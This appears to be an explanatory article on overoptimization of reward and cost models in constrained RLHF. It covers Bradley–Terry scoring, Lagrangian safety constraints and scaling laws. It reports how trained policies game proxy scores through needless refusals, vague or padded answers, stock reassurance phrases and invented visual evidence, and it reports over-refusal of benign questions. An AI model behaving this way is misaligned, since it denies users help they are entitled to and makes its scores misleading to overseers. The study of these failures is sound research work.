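# Reward and cost model overoptimization under constrained fine-tuning

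## What is the model trained on, and what does overoptimization mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so people don't score every answer the model writes during training. Instead, developers collect a fixed set of judgements, train a second network to predict them, and use its predictions as scores. Researchers call the language model the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Training shifts those probabilities toward answers with higher predicted scores.

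In the constrained version of the method, a reward model predicts a score for how helpful an answer is, and a cost model predicts a score for how harmful it is. Training raises the reward score while keeping the average cost score below a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University brought this design to language models in October 2023 with *Safe RLHF*, using it to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters. Their objective is still a common starting point. For example, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard constrained problem and uses the reward and cost models that the Peking group released.

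The reward and cost scores are proxies that only approximate the judgement they replace. A policy can raise its reward score or lower its cost score without giving better or safer answers.

### From comparisons to a helpfulness score

People find it hard to grade an answer on a scale and much easier to say which of two answers is better. Annotators therefore see a prompt $x$ with two answers and pick one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns those picks into scores. It assumes that each answer $y$ has a hidden score $R(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

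$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another wins about 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95 percent.

To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the data:

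$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A pair adds almost nothing to the loss when the preferred answer leads by a wide margin, and a lot when it trails.

The loss depends only on differences between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's reward. The loss also carries no information about why an annotator preferred an answer. If longer answers tended to win, length is a good predictor of the recorded choices, and the fitted network may well rely on it.

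Across three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues' reward models ranked between 76 and 78 percent of test pairs the way the annotators had. The annotators agreed with one another on only 69 percent of helpfulness comparisons, so part of the error comes from the annotators' inconsistent judgements.

### A harm score with a fixed zero

A limit on average harm requires a scale with a fixed reference point, which comparisons can't provide. If adding 10 to every cost score doesn't change the loss, then "average cost at most zero" has no definite meaning.

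Dai and colleagues fixed the zero with a second kind of label. Their annotators first marked each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, among them hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. They then ranked the answers twice, once for harmlessness and once, separately, for helpfulness. In the harm data $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of a pair, and each answer carries a sign $s$, which is $+1$ if it is harmful and $-1$ if it is harmless. The cost model $C$ minimizes

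$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The first expectation is the Bradley–Terry loss again. The second pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and the scores of harmless answers below zero.

Each safe or unsafe label in the second half of the loss can be read as one more comparison, against a hypothetical answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. A harmful answer $y$ should be judged more harmful than $y_0$, which under Bradley–Terry happens with probability $\sigma(C(x,y) - 0)$. A harmless answer should be judged less harmful than $y_0$, which happens with probability $\sigma(0 - C(x,y))$. Both expressions equal the loss's $\sigma(s \cdot C(x,y))$, where $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for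 a harmless one.

Zero now separates harmful answers from harmless ones. The distance from zero is less meaningful, because no annotator judged whether an answer scored −6 was twice as safe as one scored −3. This matters later because the constraint averages these distances. The cost models put between 85 and 96 percent of test answers on the correct side of zero but ranked only 74 to 76 percent of pairs correctly, so they are better at telling harmful answers from harmless ones than at ordering answers by how harmful they are.

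### The constrained problem

Write $r$ and $c$ for the reward and cost scores, $\pi$ for the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, which is the frozen model from which fine-tuning starts. In the form given by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

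where the averages run over prompts and over the policy's own answers.

The middle term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's probability for it. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves toward answers that the reference model would seldom produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift. The penalty makes sense because the scores are most trustworthy on answers like the ones the annotators saw. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty only limits how far the policy can move in response to a bad score and does nothing to improve the score. It also notes that some recent large-scale training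 runs omit the penalty.

The constraint applies to the average cost. Dai and colleagues first wrote down a stricter problem in which every answer to every prompt must have a cost of zero or less. They saw no straightforward way to guarantee that with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. They set the threshold $\tau$ at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two.

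To solve a problem of this kind, one usually folds the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training maximizes this expression over the policy and minimizes it over the multiplier $\lambda$. While the average cost is over the limit, the last bracket is positive and the multiplier rises, so each unit of cost counts for more in the next policy update. While the average is under the limit, the multiplier falls, to zero if necessary, and training goes back to increasing reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the limit as a cost budget and the multiplier as a penalty that grows when the policy exceeds that budget. Chittepu and colleagues use a term from economics and call the multiplier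 a shadow price for harm.

For any given value of the multiplier, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the combined score $r - \lambda c$. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost of this policy never increases as $\lambda$ rises. They also show that if the best multiplier is above zero, the average cost lands exactly on the threshold. (The proof assumes bounded scores and at least one policy that stays strictly inside the limit.)

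That formula implies that the constrained policy at the solution is the same one that fixed weighting would produce, meaning training on reward minus a constant times cost, if the constant equaled the final multiplier. Any difference a constraint makes to exploitation must therefore come from how the multiplier gets its value, from what happens before training reaches the solution, or from real training stopping short of the ideal solution.

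As the multiplier $\lambda$ grows, the combined score grows with it, so a KL penalty with a fixed $\beta$ restrains the policy less and less. The implementation by Dai and colleagues avoids this by dividing the combined score by $1+\lambda$ and leaving the weight on the KL term unchanged. A high multiplier then shifts the balance from reward to cost without weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model.

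### Good scores, worse answers

Training a policy too long against a proxy score leads to a failure usually called overoptimization. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An overoptimized policy improves on what the proxy measures, even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks what people wanted.

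*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported this effect with human judges. As the policy trained against a reward model, its summaries improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Tracing the whole curve this way takes an enormous number of human judgements, so in October 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with another model.

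The researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, just as a reward model is normally trained on human ones. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Because the gold model costs almost nothing to run, they could measure the policy's "true" quality throughout the optimization.

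They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. Its divergence from the starting model follows directly from $n$, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Reinforcement learning changes the weights step by step. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from where it began. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two short formulas fit the curves:

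$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the gain in gold score per unit of distance before any erosion, and $\beta$ determines how fast that gain erodes. These $\beta$s are unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so its decline is more drawn out. The reinforcement learning formula breaks down very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

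Gao and colleagues connect each coefficient with a different effect. They connect $\alpha$ with noise in the proxy's scores. Some answers score highly partly by luck, so picking the top scorer yields less improvement than the scores indicate. Under their assumptions about the noise, this slows the gain but can't reverse it. They connect $\beta$ with a second effect, which can cause a reversal. Far from the starting model, the policy writes answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and patterns that held in that data no longer hold. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, but only up to a certain length. As the proxies got larger, $\beta$ shrank steadily. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on proxy size.

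This interpretation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after finding the formulas by trial and error. However, they chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

For example, when asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy gave "A sponge" among its first ten answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among the first hundred answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for individual prompts are noisy (at 30,000 answers the gold score was up again), and the clean curves appear only in averages over many questions.

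In these experiments, the KL penalty made the policy stop drifting from the reference model sooner, much as early stopping would, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. In a textbook, Lambert takes the opposite view, that a stronger penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given distance.

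These results are from 2022, on GPT-3-era models. Later work broadly agrees with them but differs in some details. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) repeated the best-of-$n$ experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to test how the peak depends on the number of comparisons $M$. The best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only about 40 percent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits about as well. The paper's theory implies that the distance a policy can usefully travel, measured in KL divergence,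 should also grow only with the logarithm of the data.

The fall in gold score may be milder than the 2022 curves suggest. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from current open model families, with a KL penalty throughout, and judged them with two 8-billion-parameter gold scorers. The gold score levelled off and fell at most a tenth of a standard deviation below its peak. Yet by the end of training, between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. This is compatible with the older finding, since a policy that stops early stays near the top of the curve.

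This result is a good reason to distinguish exploitation from overoptimization. Exploitation means improving a proxy score through a feature that does not improve what the score is meant to measure. Overoptimization means training past the point where a better proxy score still means a better answer, whether quality then falls or merely stalls. A policy can exploit the proxy heavily while its true quality holds steady, so anyone who watches only for a drop in quality will miss the exploitation.

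All of these experiments are limited because the gold scorer is itself a reward model. The curves therefore show how a small network's scores diverge from a large one's, and people's judgments may diverge from both. The experiments also involve only a single score, with no constraint on a second.

### One question, three answers

An example shows what the second score adds. A user asks, "Paracetamol isn't touching my back pain. Can I take ibuprofen as well, and how much?" The question is borderline because dosing advice is ordinary pharmacy information but also appears in conversations about overdose. In this example, the policy can give three answers. The full answer gives the usual doses and daily maximums and explains who should avoid ibuprofen. The refusing answer says that it can't give medical advice and recommends a doctor. The long but vague answer spends six paragraphs on back pain,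 reading the label and talking to a pharmacist, without giving a dose.

All the scores in this table are invented.

| Answer | Reward $r$ | Cost $c$ | $r - \lambda c$ at $\lambda = 0$ | at $\lambda = 1$ | at $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.0 | +1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| Long but vague | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Refusing | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

The full answer wins when the multiplier is 0, the vague answer wins at 1, and the refusal wins at 5. The winner changes at multipliers of 0.5 and about 2.7.

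Suppose a careful physician would call all three answers equally harmless. With equal true costs, the multiplier would subtract the same amount from each answer's reward, and the full answer would win at every multiplier value. But the cost model gives the full answer too high a cost, perhaps because it mentions drug doses, and the reward model gives the vague answer too high a reward because of its length. At a multiplier of 1, the full answer loses only because both errors are present. It would win if the vague answer's reward were 1, or if its own cost were the same as the vague answer's.

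A real policy spreads its probability over answers instead of always giving the highest-scoring one. Suppose the reference model gives these three answers equally often and the coefficient $\beta$ on the penalty for drifting from it is 1. With a threshold of zero on average cost, the multiplier settles at about 0.92. The policy then gives the vague answer about 66 percent of the time, the full answer 29 percent and the refusal 5 percent. This meets the constraint exactly, but about seven in ten users don't learn how much ibuprofen they can take.

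The numbers are made up, so they don't measure how often this happens. It is also unclear whether a policy trained on two imperfect scores, with a constraint on one of them, exploits its scores more or less than it would with a single score or a fixed weighting of the two. Once the average cost meets the threshold, the multiplier falls, which reduces the pressure to make answers look even safer. Dai and colleagues designed the method this way to avoid pushing either objective too far. But a second score adds its own errors, which can compound those of the first. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a system that samples many answers, discards those that a safety model rejects and returns the one with the highest reward. If 1 percent of sampled answers are harmful, slip past the safety model and outscore every safe answer,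 the system returns a harmful one at least 63 percent of the time with 100 samples and 99 percent with 500. The result does not carry over directly, because that system filters individual answers after training instead of limiting an average during it, but it does rule out the assumption that adding a safety score can only help.

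## How can an answer look harmless to the cost model without being a good answer?

An answer does harm through what it contains, such as a recipe for poison, a slur or somebody's home address, so a policy can lower its cost score on almost any prompt by writing less of substance. That is the right response to a request for the poison recipe. But if a user asks whether ibuprofen can be taken with paracetamol, an empty answer teaches the user nothing and lowers the cost score without reducing the true harm, which was already negligible.

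The labels used to train the cost model do little to discourage this. Dai and colleagues had annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm, and an answer that says nothing passes every check. Clarity, relevance and quality counted only toward helpfulness. The categories also cover only what an answer contains, so none applies if a user takes too much ibuprofen because the answer left out the maximum dose.

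*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a larger dataset from the same university, keeps the two judgements separate. Its example is a user who asks for the most effective poisons. One answer starts to comply and is labelled better, while a bare "Sorry, I can't assist" is labelled safer. Both labels make sense for this prompt. But Ji and colleagues generated most of their prompts to elicit a particular kind of harm, so the refusals in the data are mainly ones where refusing is correct. Such data gives a cost model little evidence about how good a refusal is when the question is innocent.

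Annotators may not separate helpfulness from harmlessness as cleanly as the instructions ask. Dai and colleagues found in early consultations that crowdworkers could struggle with this artificial split, and wrote guides to help them. If some annotators still rated empty answers as less harmless, the cost model would have been slightly less favourable to evasive answers.

Replacing the annotators with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the instructions for a model that labels answers as harmful or not. The instructions cover whether the answer is offensive, aids a dangerous act, or gives consequential advice "without modesty or care", but not whether it addresses the question. Based on the wording alone, a hedged answer should pass more easily than a plain one.

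Even a cost model that fitted its labels perfectly would favour the emptier answer. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would label an answer harmful. The score that best fits their safe and unsafe labels is

$$C(x,y) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If one annotator in ten would object to a full answer about drug doses, its score is −2.2. If one in a thousand would object to a refusal, its score is −6.9. Nearly everyone considers both answers safe, yet the refusal scores almost five points lower. The gap matters because Dai and colleagues set the limit on average cost at −3 in their later rounds. The full answer is above that limit although nine in ten annotators would call it harmless. (In those rounds they also penalized large scores slightly when training the cost model, which would narrow the gap.)

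### Refusals, deflections, vagueness and stock phrases

A policy can evade a question in several ways, which differ in how much reward it gives up. Given the ibuprofen question, it might refuse outright by saying "I can't give medical advice." It might deflect by responding to something other than the question, perhaps with exercises for a sore back. It might also give a vague answer that stays on the subject but commits to nothing, such as that people can often combine pain relievers, depending on individual factors. Any of these responses, or a full answer, can include stock phrases of concern or warning, such as "your safety comes first".

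A refusal usually scores badly for helpfulness, so a policy that refuses gets a low cost but loses a lot of reward. A deflection at least looks like an attempt to help. The experiments below suggest that a vague answer may lose no reward at all.

Adding stock phrases to an answer, which can otherwise stay the same, lowers the cost score only if the cost model has learned to associate the phrases themselves with safe answers. That association is an error in the model, such as the sensitivity to keywords that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* alleges. A refusal lowers the cost score even when the cost model is perfectly fitted.

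### How often cost models are wrong

Cost models make many errors even before anyone trains a policy against them. Dai and colleagues' cost models misordered about a quarter of test pairs, and a fourth model, trained on balanced data from all three rounds, got almost 30 percent wrong.

The cost models' accuracy at telling harmful answers from harmless ones fell from 95.6 percent in the first round to 84.5 percent in the second and 85.9 percent in the third. The combined model reached 85.8 percent. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts written to attack the latest policy, and the answers came from a policy that had already learned to avoid the most obvious harm. Harder cases would explain the lower accuracy, but the researchers didn't test this.

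Some of the error comes from the labels. Annotators agreed on safety only 66.5 percent of the time. If they disagree mostly about borderline answers, the labels also favour evasive answers, because few people would call a bare refusal harmful.

Newer safety classifiers do somewhat better. The one that Ji and colleagues trained in 2025 was right 93 percent of the time, but it flagged 7.65 percent of harmless answers as harmful. It filters finished answers and is not a cost model, though it was trained on the same kind of labels. These false alarms probably fall mostly on answers with sensitive content, since a one-line apology contains little that could trigger one. A policy trained against a score with this bias would learn to avoid sensitive subjects even where it could discuss them harmlessly.

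### Early evidence from 2022

These accuracy figures don't measure what happens once a policy trains against a harm score. The first detailed accounts came from the AI company Anthropic, which worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a single preference model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and used its score as the reward, with no constraint or separate cost model.

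Early in the project, the researchers found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question. Some recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. They reasoned that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on a harmful prompt. A policy only has to recognize harmful requests to do this, which is easier to learn than being helpful.

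The scores fit that explanation. On prompts meant to provoke harm, the policy's scores had climbed into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the preference model had few examples to learn from. On ordinary prompts its scores were still well within the usual range.

The way the researchers collected their data made the problem worse. At each turn of a provocative conversation, crowdworkers chose the *more* harmful of two answers, so that the conversation would explore bad behaviour thoroughly. The data therefore had many examples of what to avoid but gave little guidance on how to write a very good response to a harmful request. Such a response might explain the problem and try to talk the user out of the plan, which the researchers called "hostage negotiation". They partly fixed the evasiveness by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

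Another of their results is more directly relevant to separate cost models, which learn only from harmlessness judgements. Preference models trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer, which means they tended to score the less helpful one higher. The effect may be weaker in the data of Dai and colleagues, who collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgements on the same pairs of answers, whereas Anthropic's two datasets came from different conversations.

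In December of that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, attributed the evasiveness to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. For new comparisons, the researchers told workers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that engaged with the subject and explained its objections to one that was evasive. When they then compared versions of an older kind of policy, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, its harmlessness rating declined in the later stages of training. Yet a separate model, which rated harmfulness on an absolute scale, scored the same kind of policy as less harmful as training went on. The researchers suspect that the policy was growing more evasive, which would explain both results because only the new instructions penalized evasion.

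The paper's own method replaced human harmlessness labels with labels from an AI model that compared answers according to written principles. The resulting policies were "virtually never evasive", and they explained why they declined harmful requests instead of giving a canned refusal. But they could still raise their scores with stock phrases. With too much training, they became overly harsh toward users who sent harmful prompts, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their responses to such prompts. In one example, the policy correctly rejects the claim that white people are superior to others, then assures the user that they are "valued and worthy exactly as you are".

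To address the problem, the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, spread the labelling across 16 principles, and made the labels less confident. Answers seemed better afterwards, but the researchers judged this by reading samples and didn't measure it.

### Reward models often favour vague answers

A helpfulness score should penalise evasion, and it usually penalises refusals, but it penalises vague answers less reliably. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour five features of AI-written text regardless of its quality: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

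The researchers needed pairs of answers that differed in one feature and little else. To test vagueness, they started with 100 questions, 78 written by people about research on language processing and the rest generated to cover similar content. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer as a general overview that would sound comprehensive by mentioning many aspects without detail. It then rewrote the overview to be precise and concrete, going deeper into the most relevant aspect at roughly the same length. The test compared the two rewrites, so traces of rewriting would appear in both.

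Because the questions required expertise, three of the researchers judged these pairs themselves and took the majority view. Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs. On average, they scored the vague answer higher about 61 percent of the time, much more often than the human judges chose it.

The paper also reports how often a reward model's choice went against the human majority on the same pair, which it calls miscalibration. For vagueness the rate was above 50 percent, so on these pairs the reward models were no better than a coin toss at predicting which answer people preferred. In one example, the question was how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. The human judges preferred an answer that discussed particular kinds of models and training data, but the reward models favored one that listed headings such as "Diverse Applications"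 and "Ongoing Challenges" with hardly anything under them.

Padding had a similar effect. On answer pairs built from ordinary chatbot questions to differ mainly in length, the reward models scored the longer answer higher 60.1 percent of the time, while people preferred it 33.7 percent of the time. The models matched people more closely on structure. They scored the structured answer higher 89.5 percent of the time, people preferred it nearly as often, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of pairs.

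Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalize vague statements less because such statements are hard to prove false. If so, vagueness should also help with the cost model, since a statement that commits to nothing is hard to call dangerous. But their experiment included no cost scores, and its questions were about language research, not safety. None of these studies directly observed a vague answer gaining on both scores at once, so this is an inference from two separate findings.

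If the inference is right, it matters a great deal for constrained training. Write $r_v$ and $c_v$ for the reward and cost of a vague answer, and $r_f$ and $c_f$ for those of a full one. The vague answer has the higher combined score whenever

$$(r_v - r_f) + \lambda\,(c_f - c_v) > 0$$

A refusal normally scores lower on reward than a full answer, so it needs a large enough multiplier $\lambda$ to come out ahead. With the invented scores from the ibuprofen example, the refusal has the higher combined score only when the multiplier is above about 1.4. But if a vague answer scores better than the full answer on both reward and cost, it has the higher combined score at every multiplier, including zero. Lowering the multiplier can then discourage refusals without bringing back the full answer.

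### What happens when refusing pays

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied evasion in a setting where they controlled what the score rewarded. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer benign questions about images and refuse risky ones. A larger model had sorted the questions by risk. Those with no risk counted as benign, those with high risk as risky, and the rest as ambiguous. The "clean" training set had 415 benign and 234 risky questions. A second set added 260 ambiguous questions to a similar mixture.

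The scores came from fixed rules instead of a learned cost model. The simplest version looked at whether the model had refused and ignored what the answer said, apart from small adjustments for length and repetition:

| Type of question | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A model scores highest under these rules if it tells risky questions from benign ones. When it can't, and assigns probability $p$ to a question being risky, refusing earns $3p - 1.5(1-p)$ points on average and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ exceeds one third. Risky questions made up 36 percent of the clean training set, so a model that refused every question would have scored slightly better than one that answered them all. On ambiguous questions, refusing always earned more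 points than answering.

A second scoring rule removed the bonus for refusing ambiguous questions and added points for words shared with a reference answer. A third rule also added points for mentioning objects on a list of the image's contents, and deducted points for words in neither the list nor the reference answer.

To measure exploitation, Yao and colleagues had a model with 235 billion parameters read each answer together with the image, the risk label and the reference answer. It flagged needless refusals, short templated refusals, generic or irrelevant answers, and answers that were overly safe and less helpful than the reference. These are the percentages it flagged on clean test questions:

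| Scoring rule | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Plus overlap with reference | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Plus named objects | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Adding ambiguous questions raised the rates of flagged behaviour, which reached 48.1, 30.6 and 36.7 percent under the three rules for the 2-billion-parameter model. Refusals also became more common, especially under the first rule. The published rates combine all the flagged behaviours, so they don't show how much was over-refusal and how much was generic or irrelevant answers.

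Training caused at least some of these failures. In several settings, Yao and colleagues looked only at answers that the scoring rule rated higher than the same model's answers from before reinforcement learning. These answers were flagged more often than answers overall, so the gains in score were concentrated in bad answers.

Surprisingly, the third rule produced more exploitation than the second at every size, even though it gave the policy more reasons to look at the image. The researchers explain that a model could collect the points by mentioning objects without using them in its reasoning. In one example from a separate chart task, a model gave the correct answer but invented the visual evidence for it. They report no separate rate for invented evidence. On the chart task, using a vision model to judge whether answers were grounded in the image lowered the flagged share from 10.0 to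 8.5 percent. The researchers conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information in it. That is plausible, but the comparison changes both the task and the checker.

A stress test pushed models toward a single refusal template. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points, other answers with an apology or refusal word earned 1, and everything else lost 1. The judge flagged between 45 and 68 percent of answers, depending on the training algorithm and the model's size. When the most vulnerable algorithm was used on an 8-billion-parameter model, 86 percent of answers to benign questions were worse than before this training. No developer would use such a rule, but the test gives an idea of how much a policy's answers can worsen when one phrase reliably earns a high score.

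### Telling caution from evasion

Evasion is sometimes correct. Refusing to help poison someone is a good answer, and Bai and colleagues grant in *Constitutional AI* that evasiveness could be a virtue in some contexts. A rising refusal rate or a falling cost score is therefore not evidence of exploitation by itself. We also need to know whether a full answer to the same prompt would have been harmful.

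Yao and colleagues built this into their measurement by giving the judge the risk label and a reference answer, and reminding it that not every refusal is exploitation. The reference was a short refusal for risky questions and an answer with a brief safety note for ambiguous ones. The reference for ambiguous questions reflects a choice about how cautious a model should be, and someone who thinks moderately risky questions call for a refusal could reasonably reject some of the flags on them. That objection doesn't apply to the clean test set, where the judge flagged 42.6 percent of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers under the first rule.

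Researchers can measure caution without reference answers by using two sets of prompts. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, plot how safely a model responds to attacks with harmful prompts against how often it complies with prompts that look alarming but are benign. A model that becomes safer by learning to recognize harm complies with the benign prompts at least as often as before, while one that merely becomes evasive complies less often. Kim and Kumar also mixed harmless prompts into training to keep the policy from collapsing into refusals.

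Kim and Kumar also combine the two measures into one number, the quadratic mean, which runs from 0 to 1. The measures should still be read separately, because a model that refused everything would score 0.71 with perfect safety and no compliance.

This method misses more bad answers, because it counts any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, so six vague paragraphs about back pain would pass. The results of Yao and colleagues suggest that many answers can get worse without becoming refusals. Under the refusal-only rule, the judge flagged 18.3 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers on clean questions. When it scored each answer alongside the one the model had given before reinforcement learning, it rated 54.9 percent of the new answers lower. At least a third of the answers had therefore become worse without being flagged, though the scores don't show whether vagueness was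 the reason.

To catch vague answers, a judge has to assess their content, and AI judges can share the reward models' bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, without giving them reference answers. These models differed most from human preferences on length and vagueness. A specific reference answer should help, because the judge can then check whether the response includes the dose, date or name.

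## How does length raise the helpfulness score, and what happens when length is penalized?

Reward models often score an answer higher just because it is longer, even when it is vague. The bias starts in the comparison data, where annotators pick longer answers somewhat more often because those answers tend to contain more of what the reader asked for. People don't seem to want length for its own sake, since they mostly rejected the longer answer when Bharadwaj and colleagues varied little besides length. But reward models learn from ordinary pairs, in which longer answers usually have more content, and length is much easier to detect than whether an explanation is correct.

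### From a weak preference to long answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of length using three sets of comparisons between answers. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers to each prompt and was instructed to make one of them unhelpful.

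On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer agrees with the annotators 55.7 percent of the time, while a reward model trained on the same data agrees only 61.5 percent of the time. The length rule therefore achieves about half of the reward model's improvement over chance, and nearly as large a share on the other two datasets.

To find out why, the researchers tracked the reward model's scores for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed close to zero, which means the model learned little from them. The gap was large mostly for pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one. When the model got a pair wrong by a large gap, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than the one with 7 billion.

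Fine-tuning magnifies the bias because the policy controls how long its answers are. Suppose the reward rises by $a$ points per token, and that answer lengths under the reference model follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which moves the whole curve up by

$$\Delta n = \frac{a\,s^2}{\beta}$$

tokens. Take an invented slope of 0.2 points per hundred tokens and a standard deviation of 50 tokens. At that slope, an annotator comparing two answers 50 tokens apart would choose the longer one 52.5 percent of the time, which is barely noticeable. With the KL coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the policy's answers would grow by 125 tokens.

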